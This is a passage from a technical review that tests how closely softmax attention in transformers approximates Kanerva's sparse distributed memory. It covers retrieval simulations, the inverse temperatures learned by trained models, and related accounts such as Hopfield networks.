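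### Eight versions of the memory

The tests compare eight algorithms, which differ in the vectors they use and in how they weight the stored patterns.

| Algorithm | Vectors | Weight of a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Binary SDM | Binary | Exact overlap |
| Binary SDM Limited Neurons | Binary | Overlap converted to a whole number of neurons |
| Binary Neuron SDM | Binary | None computed; simulated neurons store and return the patterns |
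| Binary SDM Binary Fit Attention | Binary | Softmax, β fitted to the binary overlap |
| Continuous Binary SDM | Length 1 | Cosine converted to bits, then the binary overlap |
| Continuous SDM | Length 1 | Area shared by two caps on the sphere |
| Continuous SDM Binary Fit Attention | Length 1 | Softmax, β fitted to the binary overlap |
| Continuous SDM Continuous Fit Attention | Length 1 | Softmax, β fitted to the shared area |

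The Limited Neurons version is a substitute for simulating neurons that requires less computation. If a query and a pattern should share 3.6 neurons on average, it assigns the pattern 4 neurons with 60 percent probability and 3 otherwise.

All the tests are autoassociative, so the output of one read can serve as the next query. For the main tests, Bricken and Pehlevan generated three sets of 1,024 random patterns with components between −1 and 1, and kept only the signs for the binary algorithms. They perturbed each pattern to make a query, then let the memory read up to 100 times. They did this five times per pattern at each perturbation size, for a total of 15,360 trials per algorithm at each size. For the algorithms with continuous vectors, they changed the cosine by an amount equivalent to the number of bits flipped in the binary ones.

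The score is the cosine between the final query and its target. The plots also show the cosine before any reading, as a baseline. Reading from the memory moved the query closer to its target if the score is above this baseline, and further away if it is below.

### Agreement in 64 dimensions

The first set of tests used 64 dimensions, as in attention, and a neuron at every possible address. It covered six radii from 5 to 27, including the reference values 5, 11 and 15. Queries had up to 12 bits flipped, and at 12 bits their cosine similarity with the target was 0.625.

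The algorithms agreed closely except at the smallest radius. With a radius of 27, none of them ever recovered the target pattern from a perturbed query, as the theory of critical distances predicts. That radius covers about 13 percent of the space, so an exact match has only about eight times the overlap of an average unrelated pattern. The contributions of 1,023 unrelated patterns partly cancel, but their sum is still about 32 times as long as one of them, much larger than the target's contribution.

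In one small anomaly, performance with a radius of 19 dropped at 12 bits, contrary to theory. The drop was statistically significant only when softmax weights were combined with binary vectors. Bricken and Pehlevan suspect this combination is the cause, but leave the question open.

Retrieval is a weak test of whether two sets of weights match, because different weights can retrieve the same pattern. When a query is 12 bits from its target and the radius is 11, softmax gives unrelated patterns far more weight than SDM does. We estimate that a single softmax read still raises the query's cosine with the target from 0.625 to 0.99, because the unrelated patterns point in different directions. For a radius of 15, with a β of 9.4, the target gets only about 15 percent of the softmax weight, and the cosine still rises to 0.90. The close agreement in these tests therefore shows that the two methods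 recall the same patterns, but not that they have the same weights.

The tests also perturbed queries by at most 12 bits. Bricken and Pehlevan explain that beyond this, a query is often closer to some other pattern than to its target, so it could not return to its target. This limit seems too cautious for random 64-bit patterns. We calculate that only about 1 in 4,000 queries has another pattern within 12 bits, compared with about 1 in 25 within 16 bits and more than 1 in 4 within 18. The tests could have gone several bits further, into the range where the softmax and SDM weights differ most.

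### An empty read at the smallest radius

With a radius of 5, binary SDM stopped working at a perturbation of about 11 bits, because a query and a pattern share no addresses when they are more than twice the radius apart. An exact match shares 8.3 million addresses with the query, while a pattern 10 bits away shares only 252. Those 252 are still enough for retrieval, because other patterns are hardly ever within 10 bits of the query and so the target gets all the weight.

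When reads find nothing, the binary algorithms and Continuous Binary SDM produce very different curves because their code handles an empty read differently. The binary algorithms return a vector of all 0s, which agrees with the target in about half of the positions, so the score falls to 0. Continuous Binary SDM uses the same overlap, but its code resets the query to what it was before the read, so the score falls only to the baseline.

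The remaining algorithms kept working because neither softmax nor the overlap on the sphere has a cutoff at 10 bits. This is the clearest failure of the approximation in the tests, and softmax is the better memory.

Softmax is only better here because every query in these tests had a target. If a query is unrelated to everything in the memory, an SDM with a small radius returns nothing, which usefully indicates that there is no match. Softmax always divides its weights by their sum, so it returns a blend however poor the matches are. *Direct access attention* (Dennis, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a memory that files each value in one of 4,096 cells, chosen by the signs of a 12-number code. During training, smooth weights replace this hard choice. When a query's cell is empty, those weights are of order 10⁻³⁰, and dividing them by their sum turns them into an apparently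 confident answer. Unlike standard attention, the method therefore divides by the sum or by a fixed minimum, whichever is larger, which leaves a true match unchanged and shrinks a miss towards zero.

### The opposite failure in 1,000 dimensions

The second set of tests used Kanerva's setting of 1,000 dimensions with the same number of patterns, 1,024. The radii ran from 384 to 480, and perturbations went up to 375 bits, where the cosine with the target is 0.25. Bricken and Pehlevan checked that every perturbed query was still closest to its own target.

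The algorithms again largely agreed, except at a radius of 447. There, Continuous SDM and Continuous Binary SDM, which both use true overlaps, outperformed every softmax fit at large perturbations. The softmax fits began to decline when queries were perturbed by about 300 bits. Bricken and Pehlevan write that they "cannot explain this difference currently", except that they expect the fit to get worse at larger perturbations, where the overlap is further from exponential.

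The exception at radius 447, reported in an appendix, is important because 447 is the closest of the six tested radii to the optimum. The signal-to-noise formula gives a best radius of about 450 for a noise-free query and the 1,024 patterns in these tests. When the memory has a million neurons, 447 is also the only one of the six radii at which it tolerates large query perturbations.

### A possible explanation

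The overlap falls more steeply than the fitted line at long distances. The following explanation starts from that fact and is our own estimate.

When 375 bits of the query are perturbed, softmax with the fitted β of about 6.8 gives the target about 5.5 times the weight of an orthogonal pattern (e^(6.8 × 0.25)). The true overlap gives a ratio of about 14.5 to 1, which softmax would need a β of 10.7 to match.

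The output of one read is the sum of three parts. One is the target multiplied by its weight. The other two come from the 1,023 random patterns. Those slightly closer to the query get slightly more weight, so together they pull the output back towards the query. The rest of the random patterns' contribution points in a random direction. In the table, the length of one orthogonal pattern's contribution is 1.

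| Part of the output | True overlap | Softmax, β = 6.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 14.5 | 5.5 |
| Pull towards the query | 14 | 7 |
| Random remainder | 37 | 33 |
| Cosine with the target after one read | 0.41 | 0.21 |

The query started with a cosine of 0.25 to the target. A first read using the true overlaps raised this to 0.41, where the target's advantage over the other stored patterns was much larger, and the next read moved the query most of the way to the target. A first read using softmax lowered the cosine to 0.21, where the target's advantage was smaller, so further reads failed to recover the target. The query drifted towards an average of all the stored patterns, which has a cosine of about 0.03 with any one of them.

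By the same calculation, a softmax read neither helps nor harms when the query is perturbed by about 330 bits. Later reads are slightly harder than the first because the query then contains a little of every stored pattern and is closer to all of them. Allowing for this lowers the limit to a little over 300 bits, close to where the softmax fits declined in the tests.

The estimate assumes that the patterns are random, that the fit covers all distances below the radius, and that average weights describe a typical trial. The second assumption is the least certain. Bricken and Pehlevan say they fit over that range, but the β they report for a radius of 5 does not quite follow from it. Fitting over a shorter or longer range would change the limit.

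A result in the appendix is also consistent with this explanation. Bricken and Pehlevan report no gap between softmax and true overlaps at a radius of 431, which should give a β of about 10. By our calculation, that is enough to bring a query back from 375 bits. A direct test would be easy to run, because Bricken and Pehlevan published the notebook for these experiments, SDM_Experiments.ipynb. The test would keep the radius at 447, perturb the queries by 375 bits, and change only β, from 6.8 to 10.7. If the explanation is right, softmax should then retrieve the targets. Printing the cosine after the first read would test the estimate more closely, since it should be near 0.41 for true overlaps and near 0.21 for the original fit.

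Both exceptions occur because softmax gives distant patterns too much weight relative to closer ones beyond the range of the fit or near its far end. With a radius of 5, the distant pattern is the target and nothing is closer, so the extra weight lets recall succeed. With a radius of 447, the target is 375 bits away and a thousand competitors are about 500 bits away, so the extra weight goes to the competitors.

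### When neurons are scarce

All the results so far, for both true overlaps and softmax, assume that a memory can represent any weight exactly. The results change considerably when the number of neurons is limited.

In the 1,000-dimensional tests with a million neurons, retrieval worked only at radii of 431 and 447. At the other radii, the final cosine was about 0. The smaller radii fail because their neighbourhoods are empty. A radius of 411 covers about one hundred-millionth of the space, so a query would find one of the million neurons only about once in a hundred reads. A radius of 431 includes about seven neurons, and performance began to decline when about 100 bits of the query had been perturbed. A radius of 447 includes about 445 neurons, and performance did not decline until about 300 bits had been perturbed.

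The softmax fits also declined at 300 bits. Bricken and Pehlevan note that the fits match the theoretical critical distance, while the true overlaps exceed it. We think the match is a coincidence. The theoretical value assumes a million neurons, and at 375 bits the target then shares an average of only 2.8 of them with the query. An unrelated pattern shares 0.2 on average, usually none and occasionally one or two. This chance variation roughly doubles the noise in the read. Softmax has no such variation, but it fails at about the same distance because its β is too small. True overlaps with unlimited neurons have neither problem, so retrieval with them works at greater distances than the theory predicts.

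In these tests, a Kanerva memory of realistic size and the softmax fitted to it tolerate about the same amount of query perturbation. Adding neurons would let the memory tolerate more, but would not change the limit for softmax.

Bricken and Pehlevan also simulated individual neurons, which is the only test of SDM as Kanerva defined it. Comparing every neuron with every pattern and query takes a lot of computation, so they used 100,000 neurons and 64 dimensions. The results agreed with those of the Limited Neurons shortcut but were somewhat more scattered. Of the six radii, only a radius of 19 worked. We calculate that it includes about 78 of the 100,000 neurons, while a radius of 15 includes about one and a radius of 27 includes about 13,000, which is far too many to tell the patterns apart.

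The best radius in a memory with few neurons is much larger than the 5 or 11 that would be best with unlimited neurons, and the matching β is smaller.

### Handwritten digits and photographs

Random patterns are the easiest case for any memory of this kind because they are nearly orthogonal, unlike images. Bricken and Pehlevan first tried 1,024 MNIST digits as raw vectors of 784 pixels, using only the four algorithms with continuous vectors. Retrieval worked only with the smallest radius, 290, and only when the perturbation was small. Thousands of handwritten 5s look alike, so a query that starts near one of them can end up at another, or at a blend of several. When retrieval failed, the final cosine did not fall to 0 as it had with random patterns, presumably because a blend of similar images still resembles the target.

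The four algorithms again agreed well. This is weak support for the approximation, since for most radii they agreed in failing.

Bricken and Pehlevan then trained a matrix, as a transformer does, to project each image to a vector of 64 numbers before the memory compares them. The memory held all 60,000 MNIST training images, or all 50,000 from CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles that they converted to greyscale. In each training step, the program perturbed 128 images by the equivalent of 10 to 100 bits. It projected these queries and all the stored images, scaled the resulting vectors to length 1, and weighted the stored images by softmax, with β fitted to the chosen radius. The output was the weighted average of the original images, and training adjusted the matrix to bring that average closer to the target. Each training run went through the whole collection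 ten times, and they did three runs for every radius.

The projection greatly improved retrieval for radii of 5, 9 and 11, even though the memory held about 50 times as many images as before. For radii of 15 and above, performance was the same at every level of perturbation. Bricken and Pehlevan suggest that these radii are too large for so many correlated patterns.

A rough calculation supports this. With a radius of 15, an exact match has about 82,000 times the average overlap of a random pattern. Against 60,000 random patterns, the exact match would get only 58 percent of the total weight, and a target 10 bits away would get less than a tenth. The other images would get the rest, and because images have a great deal in common, they would add up to something like the average image instead of cancelling out. Returning nearly the same average for every query would produce a flat line. With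 a radius of 11, an exact match would get more than 99 percent of the weight.

The test then replaced softmax with the binary or continuous overlap, without retraining the matrix. The matrix had been trained only with softmax and could have come to depend on some peculiarity of it, but the overlaps did about as well. The one major difference was at a radius of 5, where the binary overlap again vanished at large perturbations. These results support the approximation better than those on the raw digits, because here the methods all succeeded, and on data that are far from random.

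The system worked less well as a memory for new images. In tests with perturbations of up to 300 bits, performance fell off beyond 100, the most used in training. It was also clearly worse on images from outside the training collection. Average cosines looked similar for digits and photographs, but in the examples that Bricken and Pehlevan inspected, the memory found the right photograph much less often than the right digit. They describe the projections as a proof of concept and did little to tune them.

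Bricken and Pehlevan also varied the number of neurons in this test, from 3 billion to 10²⁰. Retrieval worsened gradually as the number of neurons fell, and it worsened more with the continuous overlap than with the binary one. With a radius of 11 and 3 billion neurons, the binary version stayed above the baseline but the continuous version did not. This surprised them, and they attribute it to the smaller overlaps on the sphere. The neuron counts are consistent with that explanation, since a binary neighbourhood of this radius would contain about 150 neurons and a cap on the sphere about five.

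Kanerva's fixed, random neurons seem poorly suited to data like these, because few of them lie near the images. *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* makes the stronger claim that such a memory cannot model real-world data effectively, and lets the neurons move to where the data are. Attention does not have this problem, because it compares the query with the patterns themselves.

### Related tests by other groups

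No other group appears to have published a replication of these experiments, so the comparison between overlaps and softmax depends on a single set of simulations. Several other studies test one of the two.

Brogliato, Chada and Linhares simulated Kanerva's memory in *Sparse distributed memory: understanding the speed and robustness of expert memory* (2014). They used a million neurons with 1,000-bit and 256-bit addresses, stored up to 50,000 patterns, and tried queries at every possible distance from the target. The critical distance was a band in which some queries returned to the target and others did not. Repeating the read helped a great deal at first, but six reads did nearly as well as 40, so the limit of 100 reads in the 2021 tests was generous.

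The memories tested by Brogliato and colleagues also filled up sooner than theory predicts. With 1,000-bit addresses, the critical distance was already very small after 40,000 patterns, although Kanerva had put the capacity at slightly less than 100,000. With 256-bit addresses, this happened after 20,000 patterns, although the predicted capacity was at least 112,000. They suspect uneven coverage is the cause, since one query may activate 900 neurons and another 1,100, but they did not test this. The 2021 experiments stored only 1,024 patterns, a light load for a million neurons, so their good agreement with theory may not extend to a fuller memory.

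Millidge and colleagues measured how well associative memories recover images from noisy or partly masked versions. When they masked the top half of each image, retrieval was worse with softmax than with a tenth-power polynomial as the function that separates strong matches from weak ones. They attribute this to having set β to 1 and expect a larger β to improve it. That fits our explanation of the gap at a radius of 447, which is that softmax fails there because its β is too small. But their experiments cannot confirm this explanation because they do not include SDM's overlaps.

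Dennis and colleagues cite the 2021 paper and test recall in trained models. Each model receives up to 512 random pairs of items, followed by 64 distractors, and must then output the partner of one paired item. Softmax attention and their cell-based memory both answered every question correctly. But the cue was always an exact copy of the stored item, so the test did not measure recall from perturbed queries. A memory that reads a single cell should be especially sensitive to perturbation, because changing one sign in the code selects a different cell.

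*Spiking Sequence Machines and Transformers* (2026) likens SDM to attention only in how they measure similarity. It argues that they differ in the next step, where SDM applies a hard threshold and softmax blends all the values. That contrast applies to single neurons rather than to a pooled read, and the retrieval tests suggest that the paper's comparison is too cautious for moderate perturbations.

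## The inverse temperatures of trained transformers

In the retrieval tests, Bricken and Pehlevan set softmax's β to match a chosen SDM. A transformer learns its β in training, and nothing in training pushes it towards an SDM. They asked whether trained models still end up near the β values of 9.4, 14.4 and 28.4 (35.5 in their figures) that correspond to the three reference radii. Their evidence comes from older models, namely small translation models from 2020 and GPT-2 from 2019.

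### Reading β from a normalized model

β is easiest to read in models with query-key normalization. Henry, Dachapally and colleagues (2020), in *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers*, scaled every query and key to length 1 within its attention head. They then multiplied the cosines by a learned number instead of dividing dot products by √n. That number is β.

"Query-Key Normalization for Transformers" addresses a problem with softmax and is not about SDM. Softmax responds only to differences between scores, so scores of 760, 752 and 750 give the same weights as 12, 4 and 2, with 99.96 percent going to the first item. Dot products have no upper limit, so a difference that is small relative to the scores can still reduce every other item's weight to almost zero. Cosines have the opposite problem because they only range from −1 to 1. With β = 1, a perfect match gets only e², or about 7.4,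 times the weight of a vector pointing the opposite way, so the model needs a larger β to ignore any item.

Henry and colleagues trained models on five translation tasks with little training data. Normalization improved the average score by 0.928 points on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. They later sent the learned inverse temperatures to Bricken and Pehlevan, who plotted them for all heads and layers. The values ran from 10 to 25, within the range of the SDM references. In the web summary of the paper, Bricken describes them as particularly close to the SDM with a radius of 15, which best handles noisy queries.

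However, the values were inside that range before training began. Henry and colleagues started β at log₂(L² − L), where L is the 97.5th percentile of training sequence length. L was between 72 and 79 in the five tasks, so β started between 12.3 and 12.6. Training then raised β to as much as about twice its starting value in some heads and lowered it slightly in others. The final values therefore show that training did not move β out of the range, but not that training would bring β into the range from a starting value outside it.

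The short sequences also weaken the comparison with noisy queries. Bricken and Pehlevan calculated their reference radii for 1,024 patterns, but few of these sequences had even 80 tokens. With so few patterns, the best β for noisy queries is below 9.4, and all the learned values are above that. The reference β for the best signal-to-noise ratio falls only from 14.4 to 13.3, and the learned values lie on both sides of it.

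### Inferring β from GPT-2

GPT-2 has no learned β to read. It divides dot products by √n and leaves the lengths of queries and keys free, so the score of a query q and a key k is

score = (length of q × length of k / √n) × cosine

The part in brackets acts as β for that pair. Bricken and Pehlevan called it the effective β and estimated it from the scores alone. They ran eight texts through the 117-million-parameter and 774-million-parameter versions of GPT-2 and recorded the largest score in each head. These maxima ranged from 3 to 71, and nearly all were between 3 and 12.

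They describe the maxima as lower bounds on the effective β because a cosine cannot exceed 1. If the best-matching pair in the texts has a cosine of 0.5, the effective β for that pair is twice its score. Longer texts offer more chances of a close match. The shortest of the eight texts, with 195 tokens, gave visibly smaller maxima than the others, which all had more than 700 tokens.

A score depends on both the lengths of the vectors and their similarity, so it does not determine the effective β by itself. In 64 dimensions, a score of 6 could come from two vectors of length 8 with a cosine of 0.75, giving an effective β of 8, or from vectors of lengths 16 and 8 with a cosine of 0.375, giving an effective β of 16. Recording the lengths as well as the scores would have determined the effective β.

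The bound also applies only to the pair with the largest score. Other pairs in the same head may have shorter vectors, so a maximum of 71 may come from one unusual key and be a poor guide to the rest. The maximum can also rise or fall without changing the attention weights, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax output unchanged. For example, the scores 12, 4 and 2 produce the same weights as 760, 752 and 750.

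Most of the range from 3 to 12 is below the smallest SDM reference. Bricken and Pehlevan say the GPT-2 results generally agree with those from the translation models, because the true values must be higher. That is possible, but a lower bound of 5 is compatible with a β of either 10 or 100. The GPT-2 measurements therefore don't contradict the SDM account or support it much.

### How much a β in the right range shows

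The SDM references span a factor of three, or nearly four with the printed value of 35.5. A fair comparison needs to know what β a transformer would have without any connection to SDM, and the usual scaling of attention gives an answer. If queries and keys have length √n, their dot product is n times their cosine. Dividing by √n leaves

score = √n × cosine

so β is √n, which is 8 for 64 dimensions and 11.3 for 128. The first value is just below the SDM references for 64 dimensions, and it follows from a rule that Vaswani and colleagues chose to control the variance of the scores.

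The two accounts differ more clearly when the dimension changes. We repeated the signal-to-noise calculation for 128 dimensions with 1,024 patterns and 2¹²⁸ neurons. The best radius is 23, and the fit to the exact overlaps gives a β of about 25, compared with 14.4 for 64 dimensions. SDM's β rises by about 75 percent when the dimension doubles, whereas √n rises by 41 percent. If the reference β for noisy queries stayed in the same ratio to the signal-to-noise β, it would be about 16, still well above √128, which is 11.3.

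Experiments with a fully normalized transformer show that training determines β only loosely. *nGPT* (Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) normalized all the vectors in the model, including the rows or columns of its weight matrices. Its attention multiplied the cosines by √n and applied a learned scale s to both the query and the key, so β is about 8s² for its 64-dimensional heads. The experiments trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on texts of about 1,000 tokens, with different starting values for s. In the last three rows below, training adjusted s 32 times more slowly than in the first three. The β values are approximate because we calculated them from the average s, which has a separate value for each dimension.

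| β at the start | β after training | Change in validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18 | Baseline |
| 0.9 | 15 | −0.33% |
| 0.02 | 8 | −0.09% |
| 8 | 15 | −0.09% |
| 0.9 | 10 | −0.08% |
| 0.02 | 0.7 | +1.94% |

The baseline's β of 18 corresponds to an SDM radius of about 9, well within the range of the reference values. But the final β depends on where it started and how fast it could change, and the loss is almost the same for any β from 8 to 18. In another run, Loshchilov and colleagues fixed s at 1, which holds β at 8, and the loss rose by only 0.11 percent. The run with the lowest loss in the table had a β close to SDM's 14.4, but this is weak evidence in favor of that value, since another run with almost the same β did no better than the run that ended at 8.

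Training penalized a β of 0.7, so some values are clearly too small. An attention head needs a β large enough to distinguish matches from other items. SDM's reference values also meet this requirement, which may be the only reason they agree with the trained values.

A model can also produce the same attention weights at a different β by changing the directions of its vectors, so β alone does not describe what a head retrieves. In *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026), a study of how small transformers resolve conflicting information, the normalization multiplies both queries and keys by an adjustable factor, the gain. In 64 dimensions, β is therefore 8 times the square of the gain. The gain starts at 2, which gives a β of 32. At that β, a target's score is 7.6 higher than a distractor's if its cosine with the query is 0.24 higher. With a gain of 1, the cosine would have to be 0.95 higher.

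### Real keys are not random patterns

The references assume that stored patterns point in random directions. By contrast, *KeyDiff* (2025), a method for discarding keys from a model's memory, is based partly on the observation that most keys in a head are nearly parallel to the average key, most queries are nearly parallel to the average query, and the two averages have negative cosine similarity.

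A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose every key has a cosine of 0.9 with a shared direction and every query has a cosine of −0.9 with it. The cosine between a query and a key is then

−0.81 + 0.19 × (cosine between their remaining parts)

The −0.81 does not affect the softmax because it is the same for every key. Only the second term differs between keys, and a β of 14.4 acts on it like a β of 2.7. A head with such vectors would need a β of about 76 to separate the remaining parts as sharply as an SDM with a radius of 11 separates random patterns.

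The −0.81 would matter a great deal to SDM because all the cosines in the example are between −1 and −0.62, and a binary SDM with a radius of 11 has no overlap when the cosine is below about 0.3. The memory would return nothing, while softmax with the matching β would work normally. Real heads are less extreme, and according to *KeyDiff*, they produce their large attention weights by moving a few keys closer to the average query. Still, the example shows that the approximation requires both a matching β and cosines in the range where the overlap is roughly exponential.

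### Normalization in current models

Query-key normalization has since become common in large language models, including the open model families OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*). Developers adopted it because the lengths of queries and keys can grow during training until softmax puts almost all the weight on one item and learning becomes unstable.

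Bricken and Pehlevan write that SDM "predicted" query-key normalization, because their derivation requires vectors of length 1. The method preceded their paper by a year, so they were explaining an existing result. They also suggested that if transformers work well because they approximate SDM, enforcing equal lengths could improve them. Tao and colleagues compared models with and without normalization at a larger scale than the translation models. Normalization reduced validation loss from 4.19 to 4.10 in models with 190 million parameters. At 7 billion parameters, the loss was 2.90 with normalization and 2.89 without it, and average accuracy on eight tasks was 55.5 percent with it and 55.9 percent without. Enforcing equal lengths evidently does little harm, but there is no sign that it improves predictions in the larger models.

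Bricken and Pehlevan attribute such modest gains to ordinary transformers already learning something close to normalization. Tao and colleagues tested whether differences in key length matter by swapping the lengths between tokens while leaving the directions unchanged. In a 190-million-parameter model with standard attention, this raised the loss by 0.188, about twice as much as normalization had lowered it. With query-key normalization, the swap raised the loss by only 0.00012. So a standard transformer uses its key lengths to make predictions, which SDM's weights cannot do, while a normalized transformer comes close to meeting SDM's condition.

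Current models generally use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its components and so gives it length √n, instead of length 1 as in the 2020 version. With gains of 1, β is therefore √n. Qwen3 normalizes each head separately, and its heads have 128 dimensions in the two versions that *Sable* (2026) describes, so its β would be 11.3 before accounting for the learned gains.

Those gains make the actual β harder to determine. Each dimension has its own gain, so some dimensions can count more than others, and the result is no longer the original cosine multiplied by a single number. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) explains that all heads in a layer share the same gains in common implementations. Such a layer therefore does not learn a separate β for each head, whereas the translation models that gave the range of 10 to 25 did.

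Some models do not fix the lengths of each head's queries and keys. *SwiftQK* (2026) distinguishes normalization of each head from layerwise normalization, which divides the combined vector of all heads by one number. Several recent series of open models use the layerwise form. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (2026) points out that each head's scale then still depends on its share of the combined vector. With 128-dimensional heads and gains of 1, β is 2.8 for a head whose query and key both have a quarter of the average squared length, and 45 for a head where both have four times the average. These shares can change from token to token, so β cannot be calculated from the learned gains alone.

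A variant called QUEST normalizes keys but not queries, so β can vary between queries, as in an SDM whose radius adapts to each query. Tao and colleagues compared the variants at 190 million parameters by perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better). On clean text, QUEST scored 116, full normalization 112 and standard attention 123, so letting β vary between queries did not help in that test.

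### Inverse temperatures that grow with context length

SDM also predicts that β should rise slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of stored patterns, m, which in attention is the number of tokens in the context. The standard transformer does not have this scaling built in, but research on long contexts has produced rules with a similar form.

Softmax spreads its weight more thinly as items accumulate. To find out how β should change as this happens, Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, gave a 162-million-parameter model a separate learned factor for every context length m from 1 to 1,024. The factors all started at 1 and were not constrained to form a smooth curve. After training, they closely followed a constant plus a multiple of log m.

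Scalable-Softmax drops the constant and multiplies scores by s·log m, with s learned for each head. A model trained this way could retrieve a number hidden in a text about ten times as long as its training texts, while the standard model failed beyond short contexts. Keeping the constant gave the lowest training loss but worse retrieval from long texts. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) also found that Scalable-Softmax helped models handle longer contexts with both of the ways it tested of representing word positions.

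The learned factors are more relevant to SDM than Scalable-Softmax itself, whose logarithm was chosen by a designer rather than learned in training. But the logarithmic form is not settled. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, repeated the experiment with a 124-million-parameter GPT model and fitted β to a power of log m. The best power was 0.4 to 0.5, not 1. They also varied β on longer texts in Qwen-7B-Chat, a finished model trained on contexts of 8,192 tokens, and found that the best power was between 2 and 2.5.

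We can compare these rules with SDM by calculating how much β rises as the context grows from 64 to 1,024 tokens. The SDM figure comes from the best radius falling from 12 to 11.

| Rule | Increase in β |
|---|---|
| SDM with the best signal-to-noise ratio | 8% |
| Power of 0.4 to 0.5, learned in training | 23% to 29% |
| Proportional to log m, as in Scalable-Softmax | 67% |
| Proportional to (log m)², as in YaRN, a method for extending contexts | 178% |

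β should rise under all the rules, as it does in SDM, but even the slowest learned growth is about three times as large as SDM's. The comparison is weakened by the models' unnormalized vectors and by the possibility that query lengths also change with position. Even so, it gives no reason to treat the shared logarithm as confirmation of SDM.

Hayase and Karakida also explain why the power varies. For one query, let N(t) be the number of keys whose scores are within t of the highest score. Their critical scale is the largest value of log N(t)/t over all gaps t. As contexts lengthen, softmax cannot separate the top two keys if β grows more slowly than this scale, and it puts all the weight on the top key if β grows faster. When every competitor trails the best key by the same gap Δ, the scale is (log m)/Δ, which gives the logarithmic rule. If Δ shrinks or grows with m, the rule changes.

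This argument depends only on softmax and the arrangement of the scores. For a perfect match among orthogonal keys, Δ is 1 on the cosine scale, so β has to rise by 2.3 for every tenfold increase in m. This is the same rise found earlier for softmax, compared with 0.7 for SDM. SDM needs a smaller rise because its overlap falls almost to zero for distant patterns, while softmax has to suppress them through β.

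*Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) treats attention as kernel regression, which estimates a value by averaging nearby data points. For vectors of length 1, softmax weights each key by a bell-shaped function of its distance from the query. The function's width is 1/√β, so a β of 14.4 gives a width of 0.26. Statisticians normally use a narrower width when they have more data, so there is also a statistical reason to expect β to rise with context length, without any reference to neurons or overlaps.

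### What a sharper test would compare

Measuring a trained transformer's attention weights cannot show whether they follow an overlap curve, because softmax makes them exactly exponential in the scores for any learned β. A useful test has to compare predictions that the measurements could contradict.

One such test would predict the β of each head from its own vectors. Researchers would measure how many keys compete for a query and how close a query usually is to the key it retrieves, then use simulations to find the SDM radius that works best for those data. They could then compare the β fitted to that radius with the learned β across hundreds of heads. The results would support SDM only if its predictions were more accurate than simpler ones, such as √n for every head or Hayase and Karakida's critical scale.

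Some of the necessary measurements already exist. *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* (2026) measured cosines between queries and keys in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Ministral 3 8B on texts of 8,192 tokens. In each of four layers, it compared the last 256 queries of one head with 7,935 earlier keys, leaving out the first key because it often attracts attention regardless of its content. Measurements like these could show directly whether the keys that get most of the weight are close enough to the query to share neurons with it in the corresponding SDM.

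Another test would train otherwise identical models with softmax and with the exact SDM overlap as the weighting function, learning β in the first and the radius in the second. The comparison should include other functions that fall to zero at a distance, because the overlap might do well only because it ignores distant keys. Santos and colleagues tested several such functions in Memory Mosaics, a relative of the transformer built on kernel regression, and found them competitive with softmax. If the overlap outperformed those functions, the result would support SDM's particular weighting curve.

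Query noise offers an easier test, because SDM predicts the direction of its effect. Noisier queries require a larger radius and so a smaller β. One could train small normalized models with different amounts of noise added to their queries, each from several starting values of β, since the *nGPT* experiments show that the starting value can otherwise determine the result.

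## What the match says about what attention computes

Attention's exponential weights also follow from other theories of memory and statistics, in some cases exactly and with no β to fit. We have to compare SDM with these theories before we can tell which features of attention SDM explains and which would follow from any account of the same formula.

### The modern Hopfield network

A Hopfield network, which John Hopfield introduced in 1982, retrieves a pattern by moving downhill on an energy function, a quantity that is low near the stored patterns. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, used an energy for which one downhill step is an attention operation. For patterns x_i and a query q, the energy is

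E(q) = ½ q·q − (1/β) ln Σ_i exp(β x_i·q)

The first term stops the query from growing without limit, and the second falls as q approaches a stored pattern. The gradient of E is q minus the softmax-weighted average of the patterns, so subtracting the gradient from q leaves

new q = Σ_i x_i exp(β x_i·q) / Σ_i exp(β x_i·q)

This is attention with each pattern as both key and value. The equivalence holds for vectors of any length and for any positive β, whereas the SDM match requires vectors of equal length and a fitted β, and is still approximate.

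The Hopfield result applies when the values are the same as the keys, but in attention they usually differ. Millidge and colleagues obtain the general form by averaging a separate set of values, but the output is then no longer a step that lowers the energy, and it may not be the same kind of vector as the query. Bricken and Pehlevan acknowledge that the energy function makes it possible to prove convergence, in some cases after a single step, but they consider SDM more biologically plausible because Hopfield networks assume that the connection between two neurons is equally strong in both directions.

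In *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (2025), Smart, Bietti and Sengupta investigated why attention takes only one step. They trained a one-layer model to remove the noise from a vector, given a set of clean vectors from the same source. In two of their three tasks, the set did not contain the clean original, so retrieving a stored vector could not give the right answer. The trained layer took one step down a Hopfield energy, and this gave better estimates than continuing to a stored vector or a minimum of the energy.

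They also prove that if the clean vectors all have the same length and the noise has variance σ² in each component, attention with β = 1/σ² approaches the best possible estimate as the context grows. The exponential here comes from the bell curve of the noise. The probability that noise turns x into q is proportional to exp(−|q − x|²/(2σ²)), which for vectors x of equal length is proportional to exp(q·x/σ²).

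The same argument works for binary vectors. If noise flips each bit with probability p, the probability that a pattern turns into a given query d_v bits away is exactly exponential in d_v, and the matching β is (n/2) · ln((1 − p)/p). For 64 bits with an average of 12 flipped, β is 47, about five times the 9.4 for the SDM that tolerates the most noise. SDM can use much flatter weights because it relies on unrelated pointers to cancel each other out.

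In both theories, noisier queries call for a smaller β. Finding this effect in trained transformers would therefore not favour SDM over denoising unless the experiment also measured the size of the effect.

### Kernel regression and linear attention

For two vectors of length 1, |k − q|² = 2 − 2k·q, and therefore

exp(β k·q) = exp(β) · exp(−β|k − q|²/2)

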